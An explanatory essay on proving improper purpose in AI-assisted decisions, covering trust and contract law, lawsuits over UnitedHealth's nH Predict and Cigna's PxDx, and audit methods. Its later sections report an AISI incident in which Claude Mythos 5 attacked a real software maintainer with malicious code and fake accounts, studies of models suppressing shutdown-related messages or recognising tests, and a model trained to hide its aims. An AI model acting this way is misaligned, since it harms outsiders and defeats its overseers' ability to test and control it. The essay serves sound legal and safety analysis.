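Trustees can act for an improper purpose while trying to do what the founders of the trust wanted. The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) concerned two Bermuda trusts set up by the brothers behind the Formosa Plastics Group. Mithani explains in *The Privy Council considers the purpose of a trust* that one trust was for family members, while the other was for continuing the business and for charity, and gave the family nothing. In 2005 the trustees of the family trust used a power to add and exclude beneficiaries. They excluded the entire family, made the trustee of the other trust the sole beneficiary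 and gave it all the family trust's assets.

The trustees' power was worded broadly enough to cover what they did. But the founders had created it to benefit the family, and the trustees used it to leave the family with nothing. The judges unanimously held that this was void because it was inconsistent with the purpose of the power, according to *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd & Another v Wong & Others* (2022) by Serle Court, the chambers of eight of the barristers in the case. Lawyers call such a misuse of power "fraud on a power", although it doesn't require dishonesty.

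The legal test was still what the trustees meant to do, but their purpose was obvious from the transaction, so the judges had little need to examine anyone's private reasons. If an AI system recommended a similar transfer and honest trustees approved it, a court could set the transfer aside on the same reasoning without asking whether the system had a purpose.

That would not work for a less drastic decision. Suppose the system recommends giving one granddaughter less than her cousins because she has complained about the trustees. The power exists to divide money among the family, so the decision looks proper until somebody finds out why she received less.

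If the trustees did not know the reason, she might argue that they had taken the wrong things into account. That argument is harder to win in English trust law than in judicial review. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a court can set aside a decision for inadequate deliberation only if the trustees breached their duty, and that trustees who reasonably rely on apparently competent professional advice usually have not breached it. Trustees who had chosen an AI system carefully would presumably argue that they are protected too.

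### Powers in a contract

*Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) concerned a ship's engineer who disappeared from a BP tanker in the Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless "in the opinion of the Company" his death resulted from his own wilful act. BP's investigators, whose main job was to recommend safety improvements, thought suicide was the most likely explanation. A manager accepted their report, and BP refused to pay the engineer's widow.

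The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. When a contract lets one side make a decision that affects both, English courts usually imply a term that it must decide honestly and rationally. Lady Hale thought this included considering the right factors and leaving out the wrong ones, as in judicial review. Earlier cases had also ruled out improper purposes. BP's manager made the mistake of adopting the report without asking whether the evidence was strong enough to support a finding as unlikely as suicide, though nobody accused him of an improper purpose. BP had to pay the benefit.

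The court examined a particular person's reasoning and held his uncritical use of someone else's conclusion against the company. That could help a courier whose delivery platform uses software to suspend him. Suppose his contract allows suspension if "in our opinion" he has cheated customers. The software flags him, partly because he often disputes his pay, and nobody at the platform looks at the evidence. The platform will struggle to show that it formed an opinion at all.

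The platform's lawyers could try to avoid this by rewriting the clause to let the platform suspend any account its software flags. The condition would then be met whenever a flag appears, whether or not the flag makes sense. A court might still refuse to let the platform set up the software to punish people who dispute their pay, but English judges have been reluctant to imply limits on absolute contractual rights. Contracting parties can often avoid the rule by changing the wording of their contract. A council does not have this option because it cannot rewrite the statute that gives it its power.

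Legislatures can instead require that a human make certain decisions. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work does this for any decision to suspend a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A courier covered by such a law can object that no human made the decision, without having to show what the software was for.

### Bad faith in American insurance law

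"Bad faith" has a special meaning in American insurance law. Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's influential test in *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), a policyholder must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying a claim and knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The details vary by state, and in some, such as California, unreasonableness can be enough. An insurer can therefore act in bad faith without lying or wishing anyone harm. If the policyholder wins, the insurer may owe damages well beyond the unpaid claim.

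The test for insurance bad faith looks well suited to automated decisions, because a company can know that its software is often wrong even if nobody can explain how the software works. Two large lawsuits over automated denials of health claims might have shown how the test applies, but neither is likely to lead to a ruling on bad faith.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in November 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide the federal government's health insurance for older and disabled people. All had been seriously ill or injured and needed further care, often in a nursing home, but UnitedHealth refused to pay for some of it. Some patients paid for the care themselves, while others went without. The complaint alleges that some died as a result.

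The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the patients' allegations that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The patients allege that staff had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate because more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. They also allege that anyone who won an appeal soon received another denial.

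UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning aid used by naviHealth, a subsidiary. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not deny it. Only the subsidiary's 122 or so medical directors, all doctors, can deny care, and the memorandum says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

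Even on this account, the program may affect who is refused. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing home. If its estimates are too short, patients will face a possible denial sooner and more often, although a doctor makes every final decision. UnitedHealth replies that the coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

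In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two of the patients' seven claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of an implied promise to deal fairly under the contract. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise by comparing the documents with its conduct.

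Tunheim dismissed the insurance bad faith claim because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. He wrote that holding UnitedHealth liable would require him to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, even though bad faith seemed at first to depend only on the motive for the denials. Federal rules already govern how insurers make these decisions, so he did not decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith.

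In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers were trying to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also name those developers and hand over records from its internal AI Review Board. It argued that an ordinary profit motive does not show bad faith, but Elkins still ordered it to disclose any savings on this kind of care that it had projected when it bought naviHealth.

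She also allowed the patients to see documents from 2017 onwards, although UnitedHealth says it first used the program in July 2019. A Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, and she thought a change in practice could be circumstantial evidence. But UnitedHealth did not have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines, which she did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The patients can therefore learn much more about what people wanted from the program than about how it works.

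*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave UnitedHealth longer to produce the documents. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

In August 2026 the two sides were also arguing over whether the patients could recover part of their premiums. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients say they would have paid less if they had known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. The patients said it was too late to add it.

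### Cigna and PxDx

The lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, concerns a much simpler system. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether Cigna's policies treat a procedure as medically necessary for the diagnosis on the claim. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) did not accept that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) summarises the allegations, which draw on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's doctors allegedly used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. They allegedly denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which works out at about 100 hours in total.

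Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side stated its case, Cigna said it designed PxDx to speed up approvals. PxDx also sent claims that did not meet Cigna's policies to a medical director, who could approve the denial after checking the codes, the policy and other basic information. Cigna added that ProPublica itself had reported that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny".

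Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because they could not point to anything in their plans that required it to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, and another under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was needed.

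Patients with no right to the money could therefore still object to how Cigna made the decision, much as a claimant can in judicial review. ERISA also has its own version of the rule about purposes, which requires people who run a plan to act for the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and covering reasonable expenses. The patients did not bring a claim for insurance bad faith, and the US Supreme Court has held since 1987 that ERISA generally displaces such claims.

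Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company always sends a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and it had sent none to these three. The patients had alleged that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict her.

By August 2026 only two named patients were left in the case. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients file their arguments for a class action on 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond in January 2027. At that time, the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

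### The tool, its error rate or the decision to rely on it

The surviving claims in both cases mainly concern the decision to rely on a program after promising customers a doctor. They do not depend on how well the program worked. UnitedHealth would have broken its promise by letting nH Predict decide even if the program were more accurate than any doctor. The patients also do not have to show that the program had a purpose. Elkins's refusal to order disclosure of the source code fits this view of the case.

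The error rate would matter more to a bad faith claim, because it bears on what the insurer knew. But a reversal rate above 90% covers only the patients who appealed. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the patients suing Cigna allege that it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If an insurer with both of these rates denied 100,000 claims, about 200 people would appeal and about 180 would win, but nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800 denials.

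People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be well below 90%. But an insurer that sees the figure and never checks a sample of the denials that weren't appealed looks reckless, particularly if it saves money on each denial. On this view, people act in bad faith through how they respond once they know about the errors.

Public law could borrow that way of proving recklessness. Suppose ten stallholders ask the council to reconsider their refusals, and officers who read the files reverse nine. If the manager then lets the system keep refusing people without checking any other cases, the fruit seller has fairly concrete evidence that the manager acted in bad faith. The fruit seller does not need to know how the system works or why it marks down complainants.

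The argument from broken promises would also carry over, because English law already requires a public body to follow its published policy normally, unless it has a good reason not to. If the council's website says that an experienced officer decides every renewal, the fruit seller can challenge a refusal that software made, whatever the purpose of the refusal.

Public law should be more careful than insurance law about accepting cost-saving as a proper purpose. Insurers may lawfully try to control costs, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending. Evidence that an insurer expected a program to save money is therefore consistent with either a proper or an improper purpose. Similar evidence against the council would be more serious, because its licensing power does not exist to save money.

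The insurance test also cannot replace the rule against improper purposes, because an insurer with a reasonable basis for denying a claim will usually defeat a bad faith lawsuit even if it disliked the customer. If the fruit seller's stall had blocked a fire lane, the council would have had a reasonable basis for refusing her, so she would lose under the insurance test. An English court could still set the refusal aside if a wish to punish her had materially influenced it.

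## What can a system's behaviour show about its purpose?

A stallholder who cannot look inside a scoring system can still compare its decisions. An expert can also give it altered files and see what changes, just as one might test a licensing officer under suspicion by sending him two applications that are identical except that one comes from a known complainer. The simplest tests show only that complainants do badly, but more elaborate ones can come fairly close to showing the system's aim.

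### Comparing groups

Suppose the council's system has decided 2,000 renewals. It refused 60 (30%) of the 200 traders who had complained about the council, and 180 (10%) of the 1,800 who had not. With numbers this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the complainants may have worse stalls. If broken paving causes both complaints and accidents, even a fair system would refuse complainants more often. A statistician would therefore compare traders with similar records. Suppose among traders who passed every inspection, the system refused 36 of 160 complainants and 45 of 1,500 others, or 22.5% against 3%. Inspection results cannot explain that gap, but something missing from the data might, such as unpaid fees.

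A comparison also doesn't show which traders lost out. If the system had refused complainants at the same rate as everyone else, it would have refused about 20 of them instead of 60. The fruit seller still doesn't know whether she is one of the extra 40.

### Changing one fact

To find out, an expert can remove the complaint record from the 200 complainants' files, leave everything else unchanged and run them through the system again. Suppose it now refuses 22 traders instead of 60, and still approves all 140 it approved originally. The complaint record then made the difference in 38 refusals, which meet a but-for test, but the other 22 do not. The fruit seller is one of the 38, because her score rises from 58 to 68 and the council refuses anyone below 60.

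The other 22 might still have an argument in England, where a court may ask whether a factor materially influenced the decision. Suppose a trader who blocked a fire lane scores 41 with his complaint on file and 51 without it. The complaint lowered his score by ten points without changing the decision on his licence, and a judge would have to decide whether that influence was material.

The expert also has to decide what counts as removing a complaint. The system may treat a blank field as missing information rather than as "no complaints". If the emails stay in the file, the system may infer from them that the trader complained, and then 38 is too low. Researchers testing for bias can reach different conclusions about its size, and even its direction, depending on the cue they pick. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues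 used 14.8 million prompts to show that different cues for the same group change models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

### What one-fact experiments have found

Most published experiments of this kind concern race and sex, and many change only an applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job advertisements. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The task was to decide whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

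GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced a "yes" for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Most of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no significant gap.

Many individual results can cancel out in an average like this. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applicants got different answers in 1,396 pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black one. The 2.12-point gap is the difference, 510, as a share of all the pairs. An applicant who wants to know whether she was denied an interview because of her name needs the result for her own file, and the average may mislead her. In the market example, every change goes the same way, which is unusual.

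In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases, again changing only the names. They made 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual threshold, about two of them would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

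A result of "no difference" is weak evidence unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the data. Their test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect the smallest ones. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a name seems to have only a small effect on recent models and detecting it takes a very large sample. Models also tended to favour whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was about as large as that of race.

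*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) examined a task closer to a government decision. It estimated how much each attribute of a would-be immigrant affected the choices made by people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Broken English counted against applicants with all three, but the estimated effect was −0.33 for people and −1.87 for GPT-4. Being male also counted against them, at −0.13 for people and −0.52 for GPT-4. These models are now old. The figures also don't show why GPT-4 weighed English so heavily. The coefficient would look the same whether GPT-4 was treating English as a sign of job prospects or reproducing a dislike of foreigners from its training text.

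### Why influence is not purpose

The 38 market cases have the same gap. They prove that the complaint record influenced the system, but they don't show why. The system would have refused the same 38 traders whether it was punishing them for complaints, as the vindictive officer would, or treating complaints as a sign of disorder (such as fights over pitches or blocked aisles), as the mistaken officer would.

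The expert can separate the two explanations by giving the system the information that complaints might be standing in for. Suppose the market wardens keep a log of disorder at every stall. The expert adds the log entries for each trader's stall to that trader's file, then runs all 200 files twice, once with the complaint record and once without. If complaints mattered only as a sign of disorder, removing them should hardly change the system's decisions once it has the log.

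| | Refused with complaint record | Refused without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 60 | 22 | 38 |
| Log added, first possible result | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| Log added, second possible result | 59 | 23 | 36 |

The first result means that complaints were mostly a proxy for disorder. The second means that the disorder wardens record does not explain the effect.

The second result could also mean that the system ignored the log. The expert can check by giving a few orderly traders an invented history of fights, which should lower their scores if the system uses the log. A scoring formula with no input for the log can't use it, and if the developer retrains the formula to include it, the expert is testing a different system. This test suits a language model better, since it can read the log without retraining.

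Even if the effect survives and the system clearly uses the log, that does not prove an improper purpose. The model may have learned a pattern from old refusals, or may use complaints as a proxy for some other risk that wardens don't record. If the effect disappears, the council's decisions are still open to challenge, because it has already counted an irrelevant consideration against 38 people.

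In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a candidate's sex and ethnicity from that of their qualifications. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

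But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore gave men and women the same descriptions on 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest.

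The fruit seller's letter may also have been angry, and the model may react to the anger rather than to the complaint itself. To test this, an expert could replace the letter with a polite complaint about the rubbish, then with an angry letter about something unrelated to the council.

### Changing the incentive

If a system refuses complainants in order to reduce complaints, it should stop when refusing them would no longer have that effect. This is a practical version of the "guaranteed anyway" test for intention. The expert could test this by telling the market model that, from next month, an independent ombudsman will handle all complaints and none will reach the council.

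Suppose refusals of complainants then fall from 60 to 25. That is hard to explain if the system was treating complaints as a sign of disorder, because a stall is just as rowdy whoever answers the complaints. If the system still refuses 60, it is probably not steering towards fewer complaints. It might still be penalising people for past complaints, as a vengeful official would whether or not he expected more. A simple formula would also still refuse 60, because it can't take information about an ombudsman into account.

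Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They put 23 language models through 11 simulated settings and collected more than 600,000 samples. In one setting, an assistant that picked out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently of one another. Six ought to matter to a system that pursues a goal strategically, including whether someone was threatening to replace it and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions about acting independently.

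The two sets of features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. Conflicts between the model's goal and people's wishes had one of the larger effects, but so did instructions about whether to act independently. An expert who changes the incentive and sees the market model's refusals fall should therefore also try changes unrelated to incentives, in case the model is merely sensitive to new wording.

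Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in a model's behaviour across situations reveal more than how often the behaviour occurs. A low rate of interfering with its own shutdown could mean that a model has little tendency to preserve itself, or that it has little tendency to interfere with anything people have set up. Checking whether the model interferes less when interfering could not save it can help distinguish these explanations.

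They also warn against circular analysis, which would be tempting in a lawsuit. Suppose the market model refuses 30% of complainants whatever the wording, and the fruit seller's expert tries 40 ways of describing the incentive, testing each on ten files. By chance, about two of them will produce six or more refusals. If he picks one of those, removes the incentive and runs ten files again, he will probably get about three refusals, and the incentive will seem to have doubled the rate. He should choose the wording before he sees any results, or at least test it on fresh files.

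### Closing the first route

A person who wants something tends to look for another way when the first one fails. Suppose the market system also allocates pitches, schedules inspections and runs the complaints page, and the expert sets up a simulation in which it cannot refuse a complainant's licence. If it had been refusing licences to prevent disorder, it might order more inspections instead. If it had been refusing them to reduce complaints, it might move complainants to the worst pitches until they gave up, or make the complaint form harder to find. If it tried several methods that had nothing in common except reducing complaints, it would be hard to describe the system as merely mistaken about safety.

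AISI saw this sort of persistence in a real incident in July 2026, while testing Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a simulated network. It had internet access, and it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm resulted.

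The institute then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was. Each began with notes describing failed attempts to solve the exercise by permitted means. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and two of the eight models never did.

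This persistence shows that the system's goal was to find the flag, which was the task AISI had set. The attack on the maintainer was a means to that goal. Similarly, a market system that harassed complainants to keep the market orderly would have a proper aim but an improper method. The fruit seller might then do better to argue that the statute does not allow the method than to challenge the aim.

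### Replaying the attack with different facts

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise, which could be an innocent explanation for the attack. If it was simply mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack, just as a log showing no disorder should stop an honest officer from worrying about the fruit seller.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. When a task involves more text than a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its own work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced its misleading words (such as "personas") with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. A separate program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

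Some clarifications concerned the setting, such as evidence that the model was on the live public internet. Others concerned the maintainer, whose account was older than the exercise and had turned up only through a keyword search. The summary could also include the facts that the maintainer was outside the permitted targets and that the attack would affect real people. Another clarification was that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

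The researchers ran the replay 25 times per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. At each level, they also asked the model directly about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as completed actions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three runs out of 25.

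The drop from 25 runs to three shows that the model took account of the summary. It usually obeyed a clear prohibition, but facts that should have made the attack look wrong had no visible effect. The model carried on even in circumstances where, if asked, it would answer that a real person would get hurt, so the mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated is a poor explanation of the attack.

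The replays provide much weaker evidence of what the model was acting on instead. If the attack was a calculated means of getting the flag, the clarification that it would not lead there should have mattered. Yet as the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task, although it had mostly seen no evidence for this in the simulated world. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They think it probably comes from training that rewarded finishing tasks, but accept that their evidence is indirect because they lack details of the training. A model may also tend to continue a plan once it is in the middle of it, which would be closer to habit than to purpose.

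Other models, including two from OpenAI, showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models they compared often attacked after a version of the same model had answered yes. The gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. A lawyer who compares the answers of the council's model with its decisions should therefore try more than one wording.

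The replays suggest a fairly demanding version of the disorder test for the market. The expert could add facts to the fruit seller's file one at a time, such as a clean log, a fire officer's letter and a note that her complaint was justified. An official who kept refusing her after reading all of them would seem to have decided for other reasons. The same result from a model would at least rule out the best innocent explanation for its refusals.

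### Systems that recognise a test

All of these experiments rely on the system behaving during a test as it does at work. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the exercise's purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at spotting tests.

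The opposite error is also possible. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do in a real situation.

Bias tests are especially easy for models to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank candidates who were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked openly what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They may still have ranked the candidates equally just because the files were otherwise the same, rather than to look good to the examiner, since they also gave equal rankings when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

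Varying the candidates' quality as well helped to disguise the test. The models' responses then identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time when that answer wasn't offered. With a multiple-choice question, the figure rose to 70%, but the models also picked that answer for 74% of comparable rankings that had no racial contrast, so the options had probably suggested it.

An expert testing the market system should therefore scatter the altered files among ordinary renewals and never send two versions of the same file together. That may not be enough if a developer has deliberately trained the system to behave well when tested. The simple comparison of past refusals has an advantage because nobody was testing the system when it made them.

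### Random variation and later versions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers on the same file. In AISI's original tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who watched only one run would probably have seen no unauthorised actions.

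Researchers can reduce the problem by turning off the random choice. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did this while adding one phrase at a time to patient descriptions, on subjects such as housing or insurance. The prompt told the models to ignore such facts, so any change in the urgency they assigned could be attributed to the phrase. But Vohra and Ravikiran note that even turning it off does not guarantee identical answers, particularly when the model runs on someone else's servers.

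It is safer to run every file many times, including the unaltered ones. Suppose the system refuses the fruit seller in 18 of 20 runs with her complaint on file and in three of 20 without it. Without the complaint, she would then have had roughly an 85% chance of approval. If a trader were refused 11 times with the complaint and nine times without it, the test would show very little. In the original rerun, no approval turned into a refusal. That is some evidence that the changes were not just random, since random variation would usually push a few borderline traders each way.

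The expert also needs the version of the system that made the decision, with the same instructions and threshold. Gao and colleagues found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 had no racial gap they could detect. If the market developer has updated its model since the fruit seller was refused, finding no bias today would be only weak evidence about what happened to her.

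### Several goals that fit the same pattern

At least four explanations could account for a drop in refusals when the complaint record is removed. The other tests can help to tell them apart, because each explanation predicts a different set of results.

| Explanation | If a clean disorder log is added | If complaints will stop anyway | If the system cannot refuse complainants |
|---|---|---|---|
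| Complaints stand in for disorder | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains | Other measures against disorder |
| The model copied a habit from old refusals | Effect remains | Effect remains | No other measures |
| The model steers towards fewer complaints | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears | Other ways to discourage complaints |
| The model penalises past complaints | Effect remains | Effect remains | Other disadvantages for complainants |

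Real results will be messier than this, and a model can fit two rows at once. The second row is the most troublesome because it is probably the most common and cannot be distinguished from punishment unless the system has another way to hurt complainants. Most scoring systems have no other way, so the last column cannot be tested for them.

The table doesn't cover every possible goal. For example, the model might be steering towards less correspondence of any kind, because it learned from records in which a thick file usually meant a difficult case. The expert could test this by replacing the fruit seller's complaints with two letters thanking the council for its rubbish collection, and checking whether she still scores 58.

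## What can a model's internals and written reasoning show?

Tests of behaviour often cannot show whether a model refused someone because it copied a habit from old refusals or because it penalises people for past complaints. An expert with access to the model itself, rather than just a way to send it files, can also examine the calculations behind the refusal. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and it reads much like the reasons an official might give.

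The expert can read the weights in a simple scoring formula and see that a complaint lowers the score by ten points. A language model has billions of weights, and usually no single one stands for complaints. As the model processes the fruit seller's file, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in dozens of stages called layers. The activations hold the model's intermediate results, but nobody has labelled them.

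### Reading a concept from the numbers

A probe is a small formula that estimates from the activations whether a particular concept is present. To build one for complaints, the expert might run 1,000 old files through the model, half of them from traders who complained, and record the activations at one layer, h₁ to hₙ. A computer then adjusts the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b in the formula

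w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

until the total is above zero for most complainants and below zero for most other traders. If the formula also sorts new files correctly, the activations contain information about complaints, or about something that goes with them. Complainants may have longer files, for example, so the expert should include some long files from traders who never complained.

A judge would learn very little from even a perfect probe for complaints, because any model that processed the file would have registered the complaint in it, just as an honest officer who read the file would know about it. A probe for the aim of reducing complaints would be more useful. But to train one, the expert needs examples of the model with and without that aim, and nobody knows which aims the model has. He could train copies of the model to pursue the aim and use those as examples, though the original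 might represent its aims differently.

A sparse autoencoder lets the expert search without choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another AI model reads the passages where it is strongest and labels it. In the market model, the expert might find a feature for letters of complaint, and another for saving officials work, which he had not thought to look for.

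Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that their features can be hard to label. In their own method, one copy of a language model learns to describe a list of activations in ordinary sentences, and another learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the better the description scores.

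That scoring doesn't directly require a description to be true, and some descriptions contain clear mistakes. One in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and distrust specific details.

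### Changing a signal to see what it does

A concept can be present in a model without affecting its answer. Researchers test for an effect by strengthening, weakening or replacing the concept's signal inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They turned both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".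 The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings made little sense.

In the market example, suppose the expert weakens the signal for disorder at the stall while the model reads the fruit seller's file, and her score rises from 58 to 67. When he instead weakens the signal for letters that the council will have to answer, the score stays at 58. This suggests that the model resembles the mistaken officer, who treats a complaint as a sign of trouble. The opposite results would look more like an attempt to keep complaints down. He also needs a control, such as an equally strong change to the signal for the colour of her awning, because a large change to almost any signal can disturb a model.

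| Method | What the expert looks for in the market model | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations that differ between complainants and other traders | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Features | Concepts that are active when it refuses a complainant | Whether the labels are right and the concepts affect the refusal |
| Changing a signal | A higher score when he weakens one concept | Whether the concept is part of an aim or a belief |

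### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the legal question. The researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was trained to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a separate program that scores a language model's answers during training, and its scoring can have flaws. The researchers invented a University of Oxford paper listing 52 things that all reward models supposedly like, whether or not users do. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the 52 preferences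 and to hide that it was doing so.

Investigators therefore had to identify the single aim behind dozens of odd behaviours. Finding chocolate in every recipe did not show what that aim was, just as finding that complainants lose their licences does not show why they lose them.

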